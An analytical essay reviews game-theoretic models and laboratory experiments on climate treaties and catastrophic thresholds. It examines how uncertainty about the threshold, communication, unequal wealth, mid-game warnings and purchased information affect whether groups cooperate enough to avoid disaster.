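When the loss is above 420.5, a treaty works easily. Barrett models it in three stages: countries decide whether to join, the members choose their restraint together, and the outsiders respond. As in his six-player game, a country that leaves is worse off. If the loss is 450 and one country leaves, the other 19 reduce their total to 569 units. The country that left then supplies the missing 31, instead of the 30 it would have supplied as a member. All 20 countries therefore join.

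When the loss is between 50 and 420.5, the group would benefit from avoiding the disaster, but a country gains by leaving if the others carry on. The members could threaten to give up and let the disaster happen if a country leaves, which would deter a country whose loss was at least 211.5. But with losses that large, the remaining members would rather make up the shortfall than carry out the threat, so it is not credible and the treaty fails to avert the disaster. Raising the threshold to 4,000 units makes the threat credible, but only for losses between about 16,362 and 16,372.

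A modest treaty against gradual warming remains. Three countries join and supply 3 units each, while the other 17 supply 1 each. The total is 26 units, compared with 20 without a treaty and the 600 that would avert the disaster.

This middle zone exists only because restraint also slows gradual warming. Without that side benefit, the group and the single country would both need a loss of at least 450 to justify supplying 30 units per country. The benefit lowers this threshold to 50 for the group, since each country gains from everyone's units, but only to 420.5 for the single country.

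### What a little uncertainty does to a treaty

Barrett then lets the threshold lie anywhere in a range around 600. The table shows how large each country's loss must be for complete safety to be worthwhile for the group, and how large it must be for no country to gain by doing less than its equal share.

| Threshold | Needed for the group | Needed for each country |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 50 | 421 |
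| 590 to 610 | 55 | 590 |
| 550 to 650 | 78 | 3,150 |

The group figures and the 421 are Barrett's. The other two figures follow from his equation for a country's best choice. With a range of 590 to 610, each country must supply 30.5 units. The last unit costs the country 29.5 more than it gets back and lowers the chance of disaster by one twentieth, so the loss from disaster must be at least 20 times 29.5.

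Barrett's own table gives much higher figures, 8,703 and 9,923. His formula takes the loss that would be needed if the threshold were known to be at the top of the range and multiplies it by the number of countries. That would be correct if one country's withdrawal raised the chance of disaster by only one in twenty. But when the range is just 20 units wide, a country that supplied 1 unit instead of 30.5 would make disaster certain. The published figures therefore overstate how quickly a treaty breaks down when the range is narrow. Barrett is still right that uncertainty makes a treaty harder to sustain. With a known threshold, the loss needed to keep a country complying is about 8 times the loss that makes safety worthwhile for the group, and with a range of 550 to 650 it is about 40 times.

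A wider range also raises the amount of restraint needed for complete safety. Barrett points out that uncertainty can therefore make countries want to do more collectively while each does less, even as little as if there were no catastrophe to fear. Cooperation does not fall quite that far in the laboratory, where Hurlstone and colleagues report that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

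### Thin tails, fat tails and sharp edges

The assumption that every threshold in a range is equally likely gives the range a sharp upper edge. Right up to that edge each unit is as valuable as the last, and beyond it further restraint is useless. Countries can agree to go exactly that far. Most distributions have no such edge. They thin out gradually, and so does a country's reason to add another unit. It stops where its marginal cost equals

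b + X·f(Q),

where f(Q) measures how likely the threshold is to lie at that exact level. The group's calculation multiplies both terms by N.

Whether such distributions have thin or fat tails (the parts far from the most likely value) matters little for Barrett's question, though climate economists have argued about it at length. A fat tail spreads some extra probability over a wide range of high thresholds, so the chance that any one unit there is decisive remains tiny. The best total for the group rises slightly, and what countries do separately hardly changes. A treaty could still help them coordinate if the loss was very large, there were few countries and the distribution was tightly bunched, but even then they would do less than is best for the group.

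Barrett therefore regards the uniform distribution as unusually favourable to agreement. The ten-country model supports this when the distributions being compared have the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose that thresholds from 140 to 160 are all possible but 150 is the most likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero on either side. This range is wider than the dividing line of 15.8, yet restraint does not collapse, because units near the peak are more likely to be pivotal. The countries can hold an agreement at about 154 units, where the chance of disaster is still 20 percent, although as a group they would prefer to go on to almost 160. A uniform range with the same standard deviation is only about 14 units wide, which is inside the dividing line, so countries could remove the danger completely.

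With a peaked distribution, restraint shrinks as the peak gets lower, until even units at the peak are no longer worth their cost, so there is no single width at which all restraint fails. Fernández Domingos and colleagues likewise find that each of their four distributions has its own level of risk at which cooperation becomes possible. A government that knows only the width of the range can't tell whether restraint can hold.

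### Cautious countries and unequal ones

Both models assume that countries care only about average losses. A cautious country might stay in an agreement that a country indifferent to risk would leave. When the threshold lies between 140 and 160, a country that withdraws a unit from a fully safe agreement gains €0.95 for sure but takes a 5 percent chance of losing €15. A country that counts this loss as if it were €19 would not withdraw the unit, and the agreement could hold. In McBride's model, though, caution also makes an agreement harder to start.

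It is unclear how cautious countries would have to be. Finus and Pintassilgo studied environmental agreements among risk-averse countries that may learn more over time. They find that when learning is absent or incomplete, risk aversion can improve the outcome, but only if it is strong enough. Martin Weitzman argued that, with fat tails and no limit to how bad a catastrophe could be, the expected gain from cutting emissions is infinite. Barrett observes that every country would then cut emissions as fast as it could, whatever the others did, and treaties would be unnecessary. Countries do not behave like this, so Barrett's milder assumption seems the better guide, though it may understate how much governments fear the worst cases.

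If countries differ, each country's dividing line is its loss divided by its net cost per unit. Suppose that one of the ten would lose only €9 in the disaster and that the threshold is between 145 and 155. This country withdraws its expensive units but keeps supplying the cheap ones. The other nine can still reach 155 by supplying about 16 units each, and none of them gains by cutting back. Complete safety would remain possible with up to four such countries. An agreement can therefore survive some members who would lose less in the disaster, provided that the others are able and willing to do more.

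Who those others are then matters as much as how many there are. *Climate thresholds and heterogeneous regions* (Emmerling, Kornek and colleagues, 2020) confirms that a climate threshold can hold large coalitions together even when regions differ, most easily when the threshold is neither very low nor very high. In its simulations, Europe, the United States and China are often pivotal, which can strengthen their reasons to cooperate. Regions that are not pivotal are more likely to leave the work to others.

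## What happened when groups in the laboratory did not know the threshold?

Manfred Milinski and colleagues showed in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008) that groups can fail even when everyone knows the threshold. Each group of six players had ten rounds to contribute a total of €120. Dannenberg and colleagues later used the same group size, number of rounds and target. If a group missed the target, its players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 percent, depending on the version. Players could see one another's contributions after each round but could not communicate.

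| Chance of losing everything | Average kept if nobody contributes | Kept if each contributes €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

The last two rows are not very surprising, because players did better on average by keeping their money at a risk of 10 percent, and equally well either way at 50 percent. But at 90 percent, each player stood to gain €16 from success, and half of the groups still failed. Most groups missed the target by only a little, as Abou Chakra and Traulsen (2012) point out in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*. Falling just short is the worst way to fail, because the players have given up much of their money and will probably lose the rest.

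According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a successful group's contributions paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, so some players may have given to support the cause. Fernández Domingos and colleagues repeated the 90 percent version without mentioning the climate, and 8 of 12 groups succeeded.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change*, point out that Milinski's players could not communicate. Groups did significantly better in a later variant that let players announce what they intended to give. In the experiment by Dannenberg and colleagues, players twice proposed a total for the group, and all ten groups that knew the threshold reached it, seven of them to the exact euro. A known threshold gives players a reason to cooperate, but they may still need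 to communicate to act on it.

### From 18 successes in 20 to none

In 2012, Barrett and Dannenberg tested whether talking would also help if the players did not know the threshold. They turned their ten-country model into a game for 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in which each player could buy ten cheap and ten expensive poker chips for the group. Ten groups of ten played each of four versions. The threshold was either 150 chips or anywhere from 100 to 200, and the loss was either €15 or anywhere from €10 to €20.

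The students first played five practice rounds, each with different partners, and then played once for real. Before buying any chips, each player proposed a total for the group and pledged an amount of their own. Everyone saw these figures and knew they were not binding. When the threshold or the loss was uncertain, a volunteer determined its value at the end by spinning a wheel on a computer screen.

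| | Threshold 150, loss €15 | Threshold 150, loss €10 to €20 | Threshold 100 to 200, loss €15 | Threshold 100 to 200, loss €10 to €20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that avoided catastrophe | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Average proposal for the group | 151.9 | 149.1 | 166.3 | 167.0 |
| Average total pledged | 147 | 144 | 158 | 155 |
| Average total contributed | 150.9 | 155.5 | 77.2 | 79.9 |

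Uncertainty about the loss did no harm, as the model implies, but uncertainty about the threshold cut contributions by about half. Sixteen of the 20 groups that faced it gave so little that catastrophe was certain. The other four lowered the probability to 93, 91, 86 and 80 percent, but catastrophe still occurred in all four when the wheel was spun. Better luck would hardly have changed the result, since with these probabilities only one group, on average, would avoid catastrophe in every two repetitions of the whole experiment.

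Players who did not know the threshold proposed and pledged more than those who did, but contributed far less. When players knew the threshold was 150, 98 percent of them gave at least as much as they had pledged. Two groups missed the threshold because one player in each gave much less than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, about four in five players gave less than they had pledged.

In a questionnaire after the game, about 70 percent of the players who knew the threshold said they had used their pledge to signal their real intentions or to build trust. Most of the players who did not know the threshold said they had used their pledge to get their partners to give more. This seldom worked, because only about a tenth of them had "very much" trusted their partners to keep their word, compared with about half of those who knew the threshold.

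The players held on to their money even though they seem to have understood the risk. Just before the wheel turned, Barrett and Dannenberg asked them to guess the threshold. The guesses averaged 151 in one version and 153 in the other, close to the true average of 150. In earlier experiments with shared resources of uncertain size, by contrast, people tended to overestimate how much there was and took too much.

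Roughly 60 percent of the students said they would rather have €20 for certain than an even chance of €40, but these more cautious students contributed no more than the rest. One hypothetical question is a crude measure of caution. The range of possible thresholds was also so wide that a player would have had to treat the loss as more than six times as bad as it was for an expensive chip to seem worth buying.

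### Is there really a dividing line?

The 2012 experiment could not show where cooperation starts to fail, because its range from 100 to 200 was more than six times as wide as the model's dividing line of 15.8 chips. For their 2014 test, Barrett and Dannenberg added three narrower ranges, one less than 15.8 chips wide and two wider than that. They reused the 2012 groups for the threshold of 150 and for the range from 100 to 200, so only 30 of the 50 groups in the 2014 paper were new.

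| Possible thresholds | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Average total contributed | Lowest and highest totals | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 150.9 | 136 and 159 | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 153.5 | 148 and 160 | 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 117.4 | 80 and 139 | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 112.9 | 68 and 130 | 46 percent |
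| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77.2 | 55 and 107 | 18 percent |

The dividing line falls between the second and third rows. The average contribution fell by 36 chips when the range widened from 10 chips to 20, but by fewer than 5 when it widened from 20 to 30, a difference that could easily be chance. Such different reactions to two equal increases in uncertainty are hard to explain unless players' incentives change at the dividing line, as the model implies.

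Individual contributions changed less abruptly than success rates did. When the threshold lay somewhere between 140 and 160, a third of players still gave 16 chips, an equal share of the total needed for safety. This was the most common amount, but 38 percent gave either nothing or exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply. The best of these groups gave 139 chips in total, one short of the point at which the danger would have begun to fall. Complete safety required an average of 16 chips per player, so a substantial minority giving less was enough for the effort to fail.

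These players were also the most likely to feel let down. Thirty percent of them felt "very much" that others had betrayed their trust, compared with 16 percent of players who knew only that the threshold was somewhere from 100 to 200. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that the players facing this range, the widest, had not expected anything better.

Even a little uncertainty, just inside the line, may make groups less safe. When the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155, only four of the ten groups were completely safe, and the other six faced a 20 to 70 percent chance of catastrophe. The difference from groups that knew the threshold is not statistically significant, but with only ten groups in each version, the test could easily miss a real drop from 80 to 40 percent in the share of completely safe groups.

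Part of the trouble may have been that ten players cannot share 155 chips equally. Five have to give 16 and five 15, and nobody had decided which five. Also, when the pledges added up to too little, players who knew the threshold gave more than they had pledged to make up the difference, but when players knew only that it lay between 145 and 155, some gave more and others gave less.

The more cautious players gave no more than the others, even with the range from 140 to 160. Caution might have been expected to matter most there, because a moderate amount of it is enough to make an expensive chip worth buying.

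Barrett and Dannenberg also compared their results with twelve earlier experiments in which players could not communicate. Wide threshold ranges usually reduced cooperation, while moderate ones often had no clear effect. In Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport (2001), one of the twelve, uncertainty raised contributions when the average threshold was low. This resembles the reversal that McBride's model predicts when success requires little relative to its value. Four of the twelve experiments deserve less weight because they gave participants false information about the game and paid them regardless of how they played.

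### Does an uncertain threshold do any good?

Contributions stayed well above the zero that the model predicts outside the dividing line. Some of this generosity cost little, since a player who gave all ten cheap chips was only €0.50 worse off. With thresholds from 100 to 200, 36 percent of players gave exactly ten chips.

The threat of catastrophe accounts for some of the rest. In the *Negotiating* experiment, Barrett and Dannenberg added ten groups that faced no threshold, only the small benefit that every chip brings to each player. These groups gave 49 chips on average, compared with 77 for groups facing a threshold between 100 and 200 and 151 for groups facing a threshold of exactly 150. The last two averages reuse data from the 2012 groups. The three papers cover 80 different groups, although their reported totals add up to 120.

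The extra 28 chips gave each player another €1.40 in benefits from slower warming, but they did almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe, because nine of the ten groups never reached the bottom of the threshold range. Both kinds of group also contributed far less than would have been best for them, which was 100 chips without a threshold and 200 with an uncertain one.

Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in climate diplomacy. In the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, governments agreed that warming should stay below 2°C, but the cuts they pledged were too small to meet that goal. Threshold uncertainty would explain this gap, but so would an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The groups without a threshold, which faced such a dilemma, proposed 116 chips on average, pledged 106 and gave 49, and only a third of their players gave as much as they had pledged. A gap between goals, promises and actions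 is therefore not enough to tell which problem governments face.

### When the odds are unknown too

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Dannenberg and colleagues tested players who did not know how likely each threshold was, using a bag of balls whose mix nobody in the room knew. Ten groups of six played each version. The table also shows how many groups gave enough to meet a threshold of €100 or €120, regardless of the threshold later drawn.

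| | Threshold €120 | €0 to €240, odds known | €0 to €240, odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average total contributed | €121.2 | €101.4 | €83.0 |
| Lowest and highest totals | €120 and €126 | €58 and €122 | €26 and €118 |
| Groups that gave at least €100 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Groups that gave at least €120 | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

When the odds are known, a total contribution of €100 maximises a group's expected income, so the fall from €121 to €101 does not by itself show that cooperation failed. Giving more than €100 makes little sense, because each extra euro leaves the players with less money to protect. Purely selfish players would have stopped at €40 or less. On average, these groups did about as well as they could have hoped, but they were less reliable, and some gave far too little.

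Contributions were another €18 lower when the odds were unknown. Dannenberg and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is especially harmful, and the direction of the difference fits other research in which people avoid bets with unknown odds. But the evidence is weak, because the difference between known and unknown odds is not statistically significant in their regression, which adjusts for each group's opening proposals and first contributions. The evidence that uncertainty of either kind lowers contributions is much stronger.

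Proposals poorly predicted what groups facing unknown odds would do, and first-round contributions predicted it much better. The group that ended with €26 gave €6 in the first round, and the group that ended with €118 gave €14. Dannenberg and colleagues argue that an early contribution is credible because it costs money, and that it encourages people who are willing to give if others do. Forty percent of the players facing unknown odds said they had given less than planned because the others gave little, compared with 3 percent of those who knew the threshold.

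High early contributions may not have caused the groups' later success, however, because a group that happens to contain generous people will probably give more in every round. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to control the first contributions, for instance by requiring some groups to give a lot at the start.

These groups fared much better than Barrett and Dannenberg's, partly because their threshold could be anything from €0 upwards. Every additional €20 makes success more likely under that rule, and a group that gives €100 has a 46 percent chance of avoiding the loss. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment the threshold was at least 100 chips, so a group that gives 77 has no chance. The result of a partial effort therefore depends on whether a group can easily reach the lower end of the range.

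### Unequal wealth, and a number to aim for

An experiment with 378 students at Colorado State University, published in 2016, supports the same conclusion and also tested whether unequal wealth makes matters worse. Groups of six played a version of Milinski's game three times, without communicating. In half the versions everyone started with $40, and in the others three players had $50 and three had $30. Some groups knew that they needed $120 and had a 50 percent chance of losing everything if they fell short. Others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $120 and that missing it meant certain loss.

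When everyone started with the same amount, groups that knew the threshold reached $120 in 18 of 30 games, while groups that faced the uncertain threshold never did. Yet contributions under uncertainty were less than a fifth lower on average, and those groups had roughly a three in four chance of avoiding the loss. Even the least generous group gave $64, well above the total of about $36 that selfish players would have given. Cooperation collapsed when measured by how often groups made themselves completely safe, although the amount they gave fell only moderately.

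Unequal wealth did not visibly harm cooperation. With a known threshold, unequal groups succeeded in 21 of 30 games, slightly more often than equal groups, though the difference could be due to chance. With an uncertain threshold, equal and unequal groups contributed similar amounts. Earlier experiments on inequality had produced mixed results, and this one does not settle the question for states, whose wealth differs far more than the $30 and $50 used in the experiment.

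A third version removed the uncertain threshold but kept the same payoffs. Players knew that the chance of losing everything rose with each dollar short of $120, from zero at $120 to certainty at $0. For any given set of contributions, the odds were the same as with a hidden threshold between $0 and $120. Even so, equal groups reached $120 in 9 of 36 games, and unequal groups in 18 of 33. They also gave more on average.

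The models do not predict this difference, since they include only payoffs. The difference suggests that a hidden threshold both weakens each player's incentive to contribute and deprives the group of a number to aim for. A credible target could make up for the missing number without changing anyone's incentives, but it did not do so fully, since most of the equal groups still fell short.

### Knowing how much, but not by when

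Not knowing the deadline had much milder effects. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, groups needed 120 units, and some did not know how many rounds they had. Eight of 12 groups succeeded when the game was certain to last ten rounds, 9 of 14 when it could end after round eight, and 7 of 15 when it could end after round six. A very uncertain deadline may do harm, but differences this size could easily be due to chance.

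Players who face an uncertain deadline can protect themselves by giving early, which costs no more than giving late. If all six give the maximum of 4 units each round, they collect 144 by the end of round six and are safe before the game could possibly end. A group that faces an uncertain threshold has to give more to be equally safe, and the last part of what it gives will probably be unnecessary.

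Groups used this remedy only in part. When the deadline was uncertain, successful groups reached the target in round eight on average, even when the game could have ended after round six. In successful groups, the proportion of players who gave exactly half of their money, which was an equal share, fell from 44 percent with a known deadline to 31 percent and then 19 percent as the uncertainty grew. Under an uncertain deadline, players in these groups tended to give more if their partners had given more in the previous round. This pattern did not appear when everyone knew the deadline.

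### Farmers and fishers in Cambodia

Nearly all of these experiments used students. Schuch, Nhim and Richter (2025), in *Coordinating on good and bad outcomes in threshold games*, recruited 303 people from 21 Cambodian villages, where farmers and fishers depend on shared irrigation and fish stocks. Their experiment tested whether people find it harder to hold back from something harmful than to contribute to something useful. Everyone knew the threshold, so the experiment did not test the effect of uncertainty about it.

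Each participant divided six banknotes between a green envelope for the group and a white one for themselves, without talking to the other two members. In one version, all three received a bonus if the green envelopes held at least nine notes in total. In the other, they received it if the white envelopes held no more than nine in total. The two rules are equivalent because each group had 18 notes. Yet 80 percent of participants were in successful groups when the task was to collect enough, and only 57 percent when it was to avoid keeping too much.

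Schuch and colleagues also asked participants how many notes they expected their two partners to put in the green envelopes. In the version about keeping too much, people expected 7.0 notes on average, about one more than their partners gave. In the version about collecting enough, they expected 5.4, which was 1.4 fewer than their partners gave. People who had to hold back overestimated their partners' restraint and gave less themselves than people in the other version. Even groups of three who knew exactly how much was needed often failed, which is a warning for agreements on restraint. The results also give some reason to think that experiments in which players pay into a fund make cooperation look easier than it would be if players had to refrain from taking.

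*Principles of Cooperation in Threshold Collective Action Problems* (Schröder, Krutaj and Gächter, 2026) presents the first results of a much larger experiment, with 624 participants, that compared games with and without a threshold. People contributed more when there was a threshold, and more still when missing it led to a loss. This does not contradict the Cambodian result, because Schröder and colleagues changed what people stood to lose, while Schuch and colleagues changed only how they described the task.

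### Would governments behave like students?

The difference between 18 successes in 20 groups and none in 20 is far too large to be due to chance. Including the groups given the two narrower ranges outside the dividing line, none of 40 avoided catastrophe. But all 40 played the same game, with the same costs, at the same university. The independent experiment in Colorado also found that uncertainty reduced contributions, but by much less. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

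Governments might do better than the students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, who could exchange only numbers and decided only once, so nobody could respond to a broken pledge. Diplomats can argue for years, watch what others do and make their own restraint depend on it. In their review of other experiments, Barrett and Dannenberg note that communication works best when a few people talk face to face and can extract promises from one another. They also found that it helps much more reliably in coordination games than in prisoner's dilemmas, so more talking might not be enough when the threshold is very uncertain.

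Governments have a harder task in other respects. The students in most of these games had identical costs and stood to lose the same amount, so an equal share was an obvious solution. States disagree about what share is fair and how bad the disaster would be for each of them. A government also has to satisfy people at home, who may not want what is best for the group. Some experiments have begun to reflect this. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three, but the players knew the target.

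Perhaps the largest gap in this evidence, for treaties, is that people in nearly all of these experiments chose how much to give, not whether to join. The main exception is McBride's experiment, in which uncertainty had much weaker effects than predicted. McBride's students could not communicate and Barrett and Dannenberg's could, so the experiments differ in more than the kind of choice. A closer test of whether states would stay out of an agreement would let players negotiate over who joins without knowing how many are needed.

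## Does better information about the threshold bring cooperation back?

Barrett and Dannenberg's groups did much better when the range of possible thresholds was narrow enough, but each group faced the same range throughout. Governments are more likely to begin with a wide range and see it shrink as the science improves. By then they may have shown too little restraint and stopped believing one another's pledges, so a better estimate may come too late to help.

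Hurlstone and colleagues tested this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. They used Dannenberg and colleagues' ten-round game, in which six players with $40 each contribute up to $4 a round and lose 90 percent of what they have left if the group falls short of a threshold. Before rounds one and six, the players proposed a group total and pledged their own contributions. Ten groups knew that the threshold was $120. The other thirty began with a threshold that could be any whole-dollar amount from $0 to $240. At the start of round six, ten of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and another ten learned that it lay between $108 and $132.

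| | Threshold $120 | $0 to $240 throughout | Narrowed to $84 to $156 | Narrowed to $108 to $132 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average total contributed | $119.0 | $101.4 | $109.4 | $124.2 |
| Groups that gave at least $120 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Average chance of avoiding the loss | 90 percent | 42 percent | 38 percent | 61 percent |
| Best total for the group | $120 | $107 | $156 | $132 |
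| Total that selfish players would give | $120 | $11 | $99 | $125 |

The last two rows are predictions from a model that treats the ten rounds as a single decision and assumes that players care only about average earnings.

Groups that received the less precise warning gave slightly more than groups that received none, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They were also no safer, because a total of around $100 offers less protection when the threshold cannot be below $84.

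The more precise warning raised contributions, which jumped in round six and were significantly higher over the second half of the game than in groups without a warning. The number of successful groups also rose from three to seven, and the average chance of safety rose from 42 to 61 percent, but neither increase is statistically significant. With ten groups in each version, the experiment could easily miss a real improvement of this size.

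Only two of the ten groups that received the precise warning gave the $132 that would have guaranteed safety. That would have cost each player $22, $2 more than an equal share of $120. The players' proposals averaged about $120, which leaves an even chance of disaster, so they may have aimed for the middle of the range. Each player also had an incentive to give less than $22. If everyone has given $22, a player who takes back $1 keeps it for certain but adds a one in 24 chance of losing 90 percent of the other $18, an expected loss of about 68 cents. Selfish players would therefore stop at about $125 in total, very close to what these groups gave.

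### A warning that the threshold is higher

These warnings left the average threshold at $120. A group may also learn from new evidence that it needs more restraint than it had thought, as when climate scientists find that a danger they expected at 2°C of warming may begin at 1.5°C. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2026) tested this with 750 people recruited online, who played in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens, and the other rules were nearly the same. There were six versions of the game, each played by 25 groups.

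| Possible thresholds, in tokens | Groups that gave at least 100 | Groups that gave at least 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 of 25 | not compared |
| 50 to 150 | 20 of 25 | not compared |
| 50 to 150, then 135 to 165 | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 50 to 150, then 145 to 155 | 25 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| 150 | nearly all | 16 of 25 |
| 100 to 200 | nearly all | 7 of 25 |

Hurlstone and colleagues report these results as percentages. For the third row, given here as 24 of the 25 groups, they report 90 percent, which is impossible with 25 groups. Their significance test for that row is consistent with 24 groups (96 percent), but not with 22 or 23.

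When the average threshold was 100, uncertainty did not significantly lower contributions, contrary to most earlier experiments. Hurlstone and colleagues think this is because the range was narrower than in earlier experiments of this type. Each extra token is more than twice as likely to be decisive in a range from 50 to 150 as each extra dollar is in a range from 0 to 240. In the earlier game with the 0 to 240 range, the best total for a group facing uncertainty was $107, less than the $120 it would have given with a known threshold. In the new game, the best total was 119 tokens, more than the 100 a group would have given with a known threshold. Groups facing uncertainty gave roughly what was best for them collectively in both experiments, so uncertainty lowered contributions only in the earlier one. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differed in group size and recruitment,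 so the width of the range may not fully explain the result.

At the higher threshold, 64 percent of groups succeeded when they knew they needed 150 tokens. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, only 28 percent gave that much. This comparison somewhat overstates the harm from uncertainty, because the best total for a group facing that range was 144 tokens, and a group that gave exactly that would count as a failure. But groups facing the range did contribute significantly less than groups that knew the threshold.

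Every group that knew it needed 100 tokens succeeded, but only 64 percent of those that knew they needed 150 did. Success left each player with 20 tokens at the lower threshold and 10 at the higher one, while a player who gave nothing and let the group fail kept 4 in either case. Players who know the threshold know how much their group must give, but they have less reason to give when reaching it leaves them with less.

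Groups that learned halfway through that the threshold was about 150 gave significantly more in the second half than either kind of group that faced an uncertain threshold without a warning. They finished with about the same totals as groups that had known from the start that the threshold lay between 100 and 200, and were no more likely than those groups to reach 150. The warnings may have helped more groups reach the 100 tokens they had originally expected to need, but the evidence is borderline for the more precise warning and weaker for the other.

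Lack of time probably contributed to the failures. Five players can give at most 100 tokens in five rounds. A group on course for 119 tokens would have had about 60 when the warning came, so it needed 95 of the possible 100 to be certain of reaching a threshold between 145 and 155. It would have fallen short of that if players had given 2 tokens instead of 4 just three times. If the new range was 135 to 165, the same group could no longer be certain of reaching the threshold. Every warning came at the same moment, so the experiment cannot show how many more groups would have succeeded with an earlier one.

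### How narrow, and how early?

Hurlstone and colleagues conclude from both experiments that a warning has to bring uncertainty within about 10 percent of the threshold. This is hard to use as a general rule because the percentage means different things in the two games. The precise warning in one game, $108 to $132, extends 10 percent either side of $120. The precise warning in the other, 145 to 155 tokens, extends only about 3 percent either side of 150, while the less precise warning, 135 to 165, extends 10 percent. Both precise warnings removed 90 percent of the original uncertainty, but the size of that reduction does not affect anyone's incentives once the warning has been given.

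A better guide is the dividing line beyond which complete safety is no longer a Nash equilibrium. In these games, the range of possible thresholds can be no wider than 90 percent of what each player would have left after paying for complete safety. With an average threshold of $120 among six players, the limit is about $17, for instance a range from $112 to $128. With an average threshold of 150 tokens among five players, it is only about 8 tokens. The ranges in the precise warnings, $24 and 10 tokens, were both slightly too wide. When an agreement requires larger contributions, its members have less left to protect, so they need to know the threshold more precisely.

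In these games, a warning that is slightly too imprecise to secure complete safety can still be worth having, because it can preserve some cooperation. As the range of possible thresholds widens from $24 to $72 and then to $240, the total that selfish players would give falls from $125 to $99 and then to $11. However, the less precise warning in the first experiment did not noticeably help.

Even a perfect warning helps only if it comes while the group can still act on it. Suppose that six players need $132 to be safe but don't know it, and have been giving $10 a round between them. If they learn the figure after seven rounds, they have $70 and can still add $72, which is enough. If they learn it after eight, they have $80 and can add only $48, which leaves them $4 short. States face a similar limit if they can reduce a danger only so fast.

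The best way to locate a climate threshold precisely is to get closer to it, as Hurlstone and colleagues point out, but by then it may be too late to stop. We may also miss the signs until we have crossed the threshold.

Groups can prepare for late news about the threshold by not falling too far behind on contributions before it arrives. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Milinski and others, with a known threshold, in which a compulsory mid-game target modestly improved the chance of reaching the final target. In their own 2026 results, the proposals and pledges that players made in round six predicted what their groups gave, but those from round one did not, which suggests that pledges become less reliable as they age. Hurlstone and colleagues therefore recommend that countries submit new national pledges when the evidence changes.

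### When players have to buy the information

In these experiments, everyone received the information at the same time and for free. Governments have to pay for research and monitoring, and they can keep the results to themselves. Stangenberg and Xu (2025), in *You Know, So I Know!*, studied this with students at the University of Groningen. In each of twelve rounds, two randomly matched players had 10 units each and could give 0, 5 or 10. If their combined contributions reached the threshold, each received 15 units. Otherwise, they lost what they had given. The threshold was equally likely to be 10, which one player could meet alone, or 20, which required both to give everything.

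In one version the players knew only these odds. In two others they could pay 10 cents for a private signal that was right 90 percent of the time. In one of those two, the partner could see whether a player had bought a signal, but not the signal itself.

| | No signals | Purchases hidden | Purchases visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that reached the threshold | 27 percent | 39 percent | 50 percent |
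| Pairs in which both players bought a signal | – | 40 percent | 54 percent |
| Success rate when both bought a signal | – | 54 percent | 69 percent |

The option to buy information raised the success rate by 12 percentage points, and making the purchases visible raised it by another 11. Pairs in which only one player bought a signal, or neither did, were not significantly more successful than pairs that had no such option.

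Two informed players face a coordination problem after a signal that the threshold is high, because a player who gives 10 units loses them all unless the partner also gives 10. As a result, there are two equilibria in which both players buy signals. In either equilibrium, each player gives 5 units after a low signal. In the better one, each gives 10 after a high signal, and they succeed about 90 percent of the time. In the other, they give nothing after a high signal and succeed about 40 percent of the time.

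When purchases were hidden, 51 percent of buyers planned to give 5 after a low signal and nothing after a high one, and only 35 percent planned to give 5 after a low signal and 10 after a high one. When purchases were visible and both players had bought a signal, 24 percent chose the first plan and 68 percent chose the second. A player who saw the partner pay for a signal could infer that the partner had probably received the same signal and was probably willing to act on it.

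Visibility also made it more common for both players to buy. If pairs with the same information had succeeded only as often as they did when purchases were hidden, that change would have produced about a third of the 11-point gain. The rest comes from better coordination between equally informed players.

Stangenberg and Xu also ran versions in which the computer decided who received a signal. In these versions, having a signal no longer raised contributions by itself, although players still gave more when they saw that their partner had one too. Some of the benefit of buying information may therefore come from the kind of people who choose to buy it. Publicly funded science reaches governments whether or not they asked for it, so it may not bring the full benefit.

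### What is it worth to know the threshold?

Fernández Domingos and colleagues calculate how much a single member of a group would pay to learn the threshold. As before, cooperating costs a fraction c of the member's wealth, and a group that fails loses everything with probability r. If the threshold is M, the member's expected gain from cooperating is

g(M) = r × Pr(pivotal when the threshold is M) − c.

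A member who does not know M has to make the same choice for every possible threshold, so the best it can expect is the average of g, or zero if that average is negative. A member who knows M can cooperate only when g is positive. The value of information, V, is the difference:

V = E[max(g, 0)] − max(E[g], 0),

where E stands for the average over all possible thresholds.

V can never exceed c, because a member who knows nothing about the threshold can always cooperate. Doing so secures every benefit that knowledge could bring and at worst wastes the cost of cooperating, so information can save at most c. Information is worth nothing to a member who would make the same choice whatever the threshold is.

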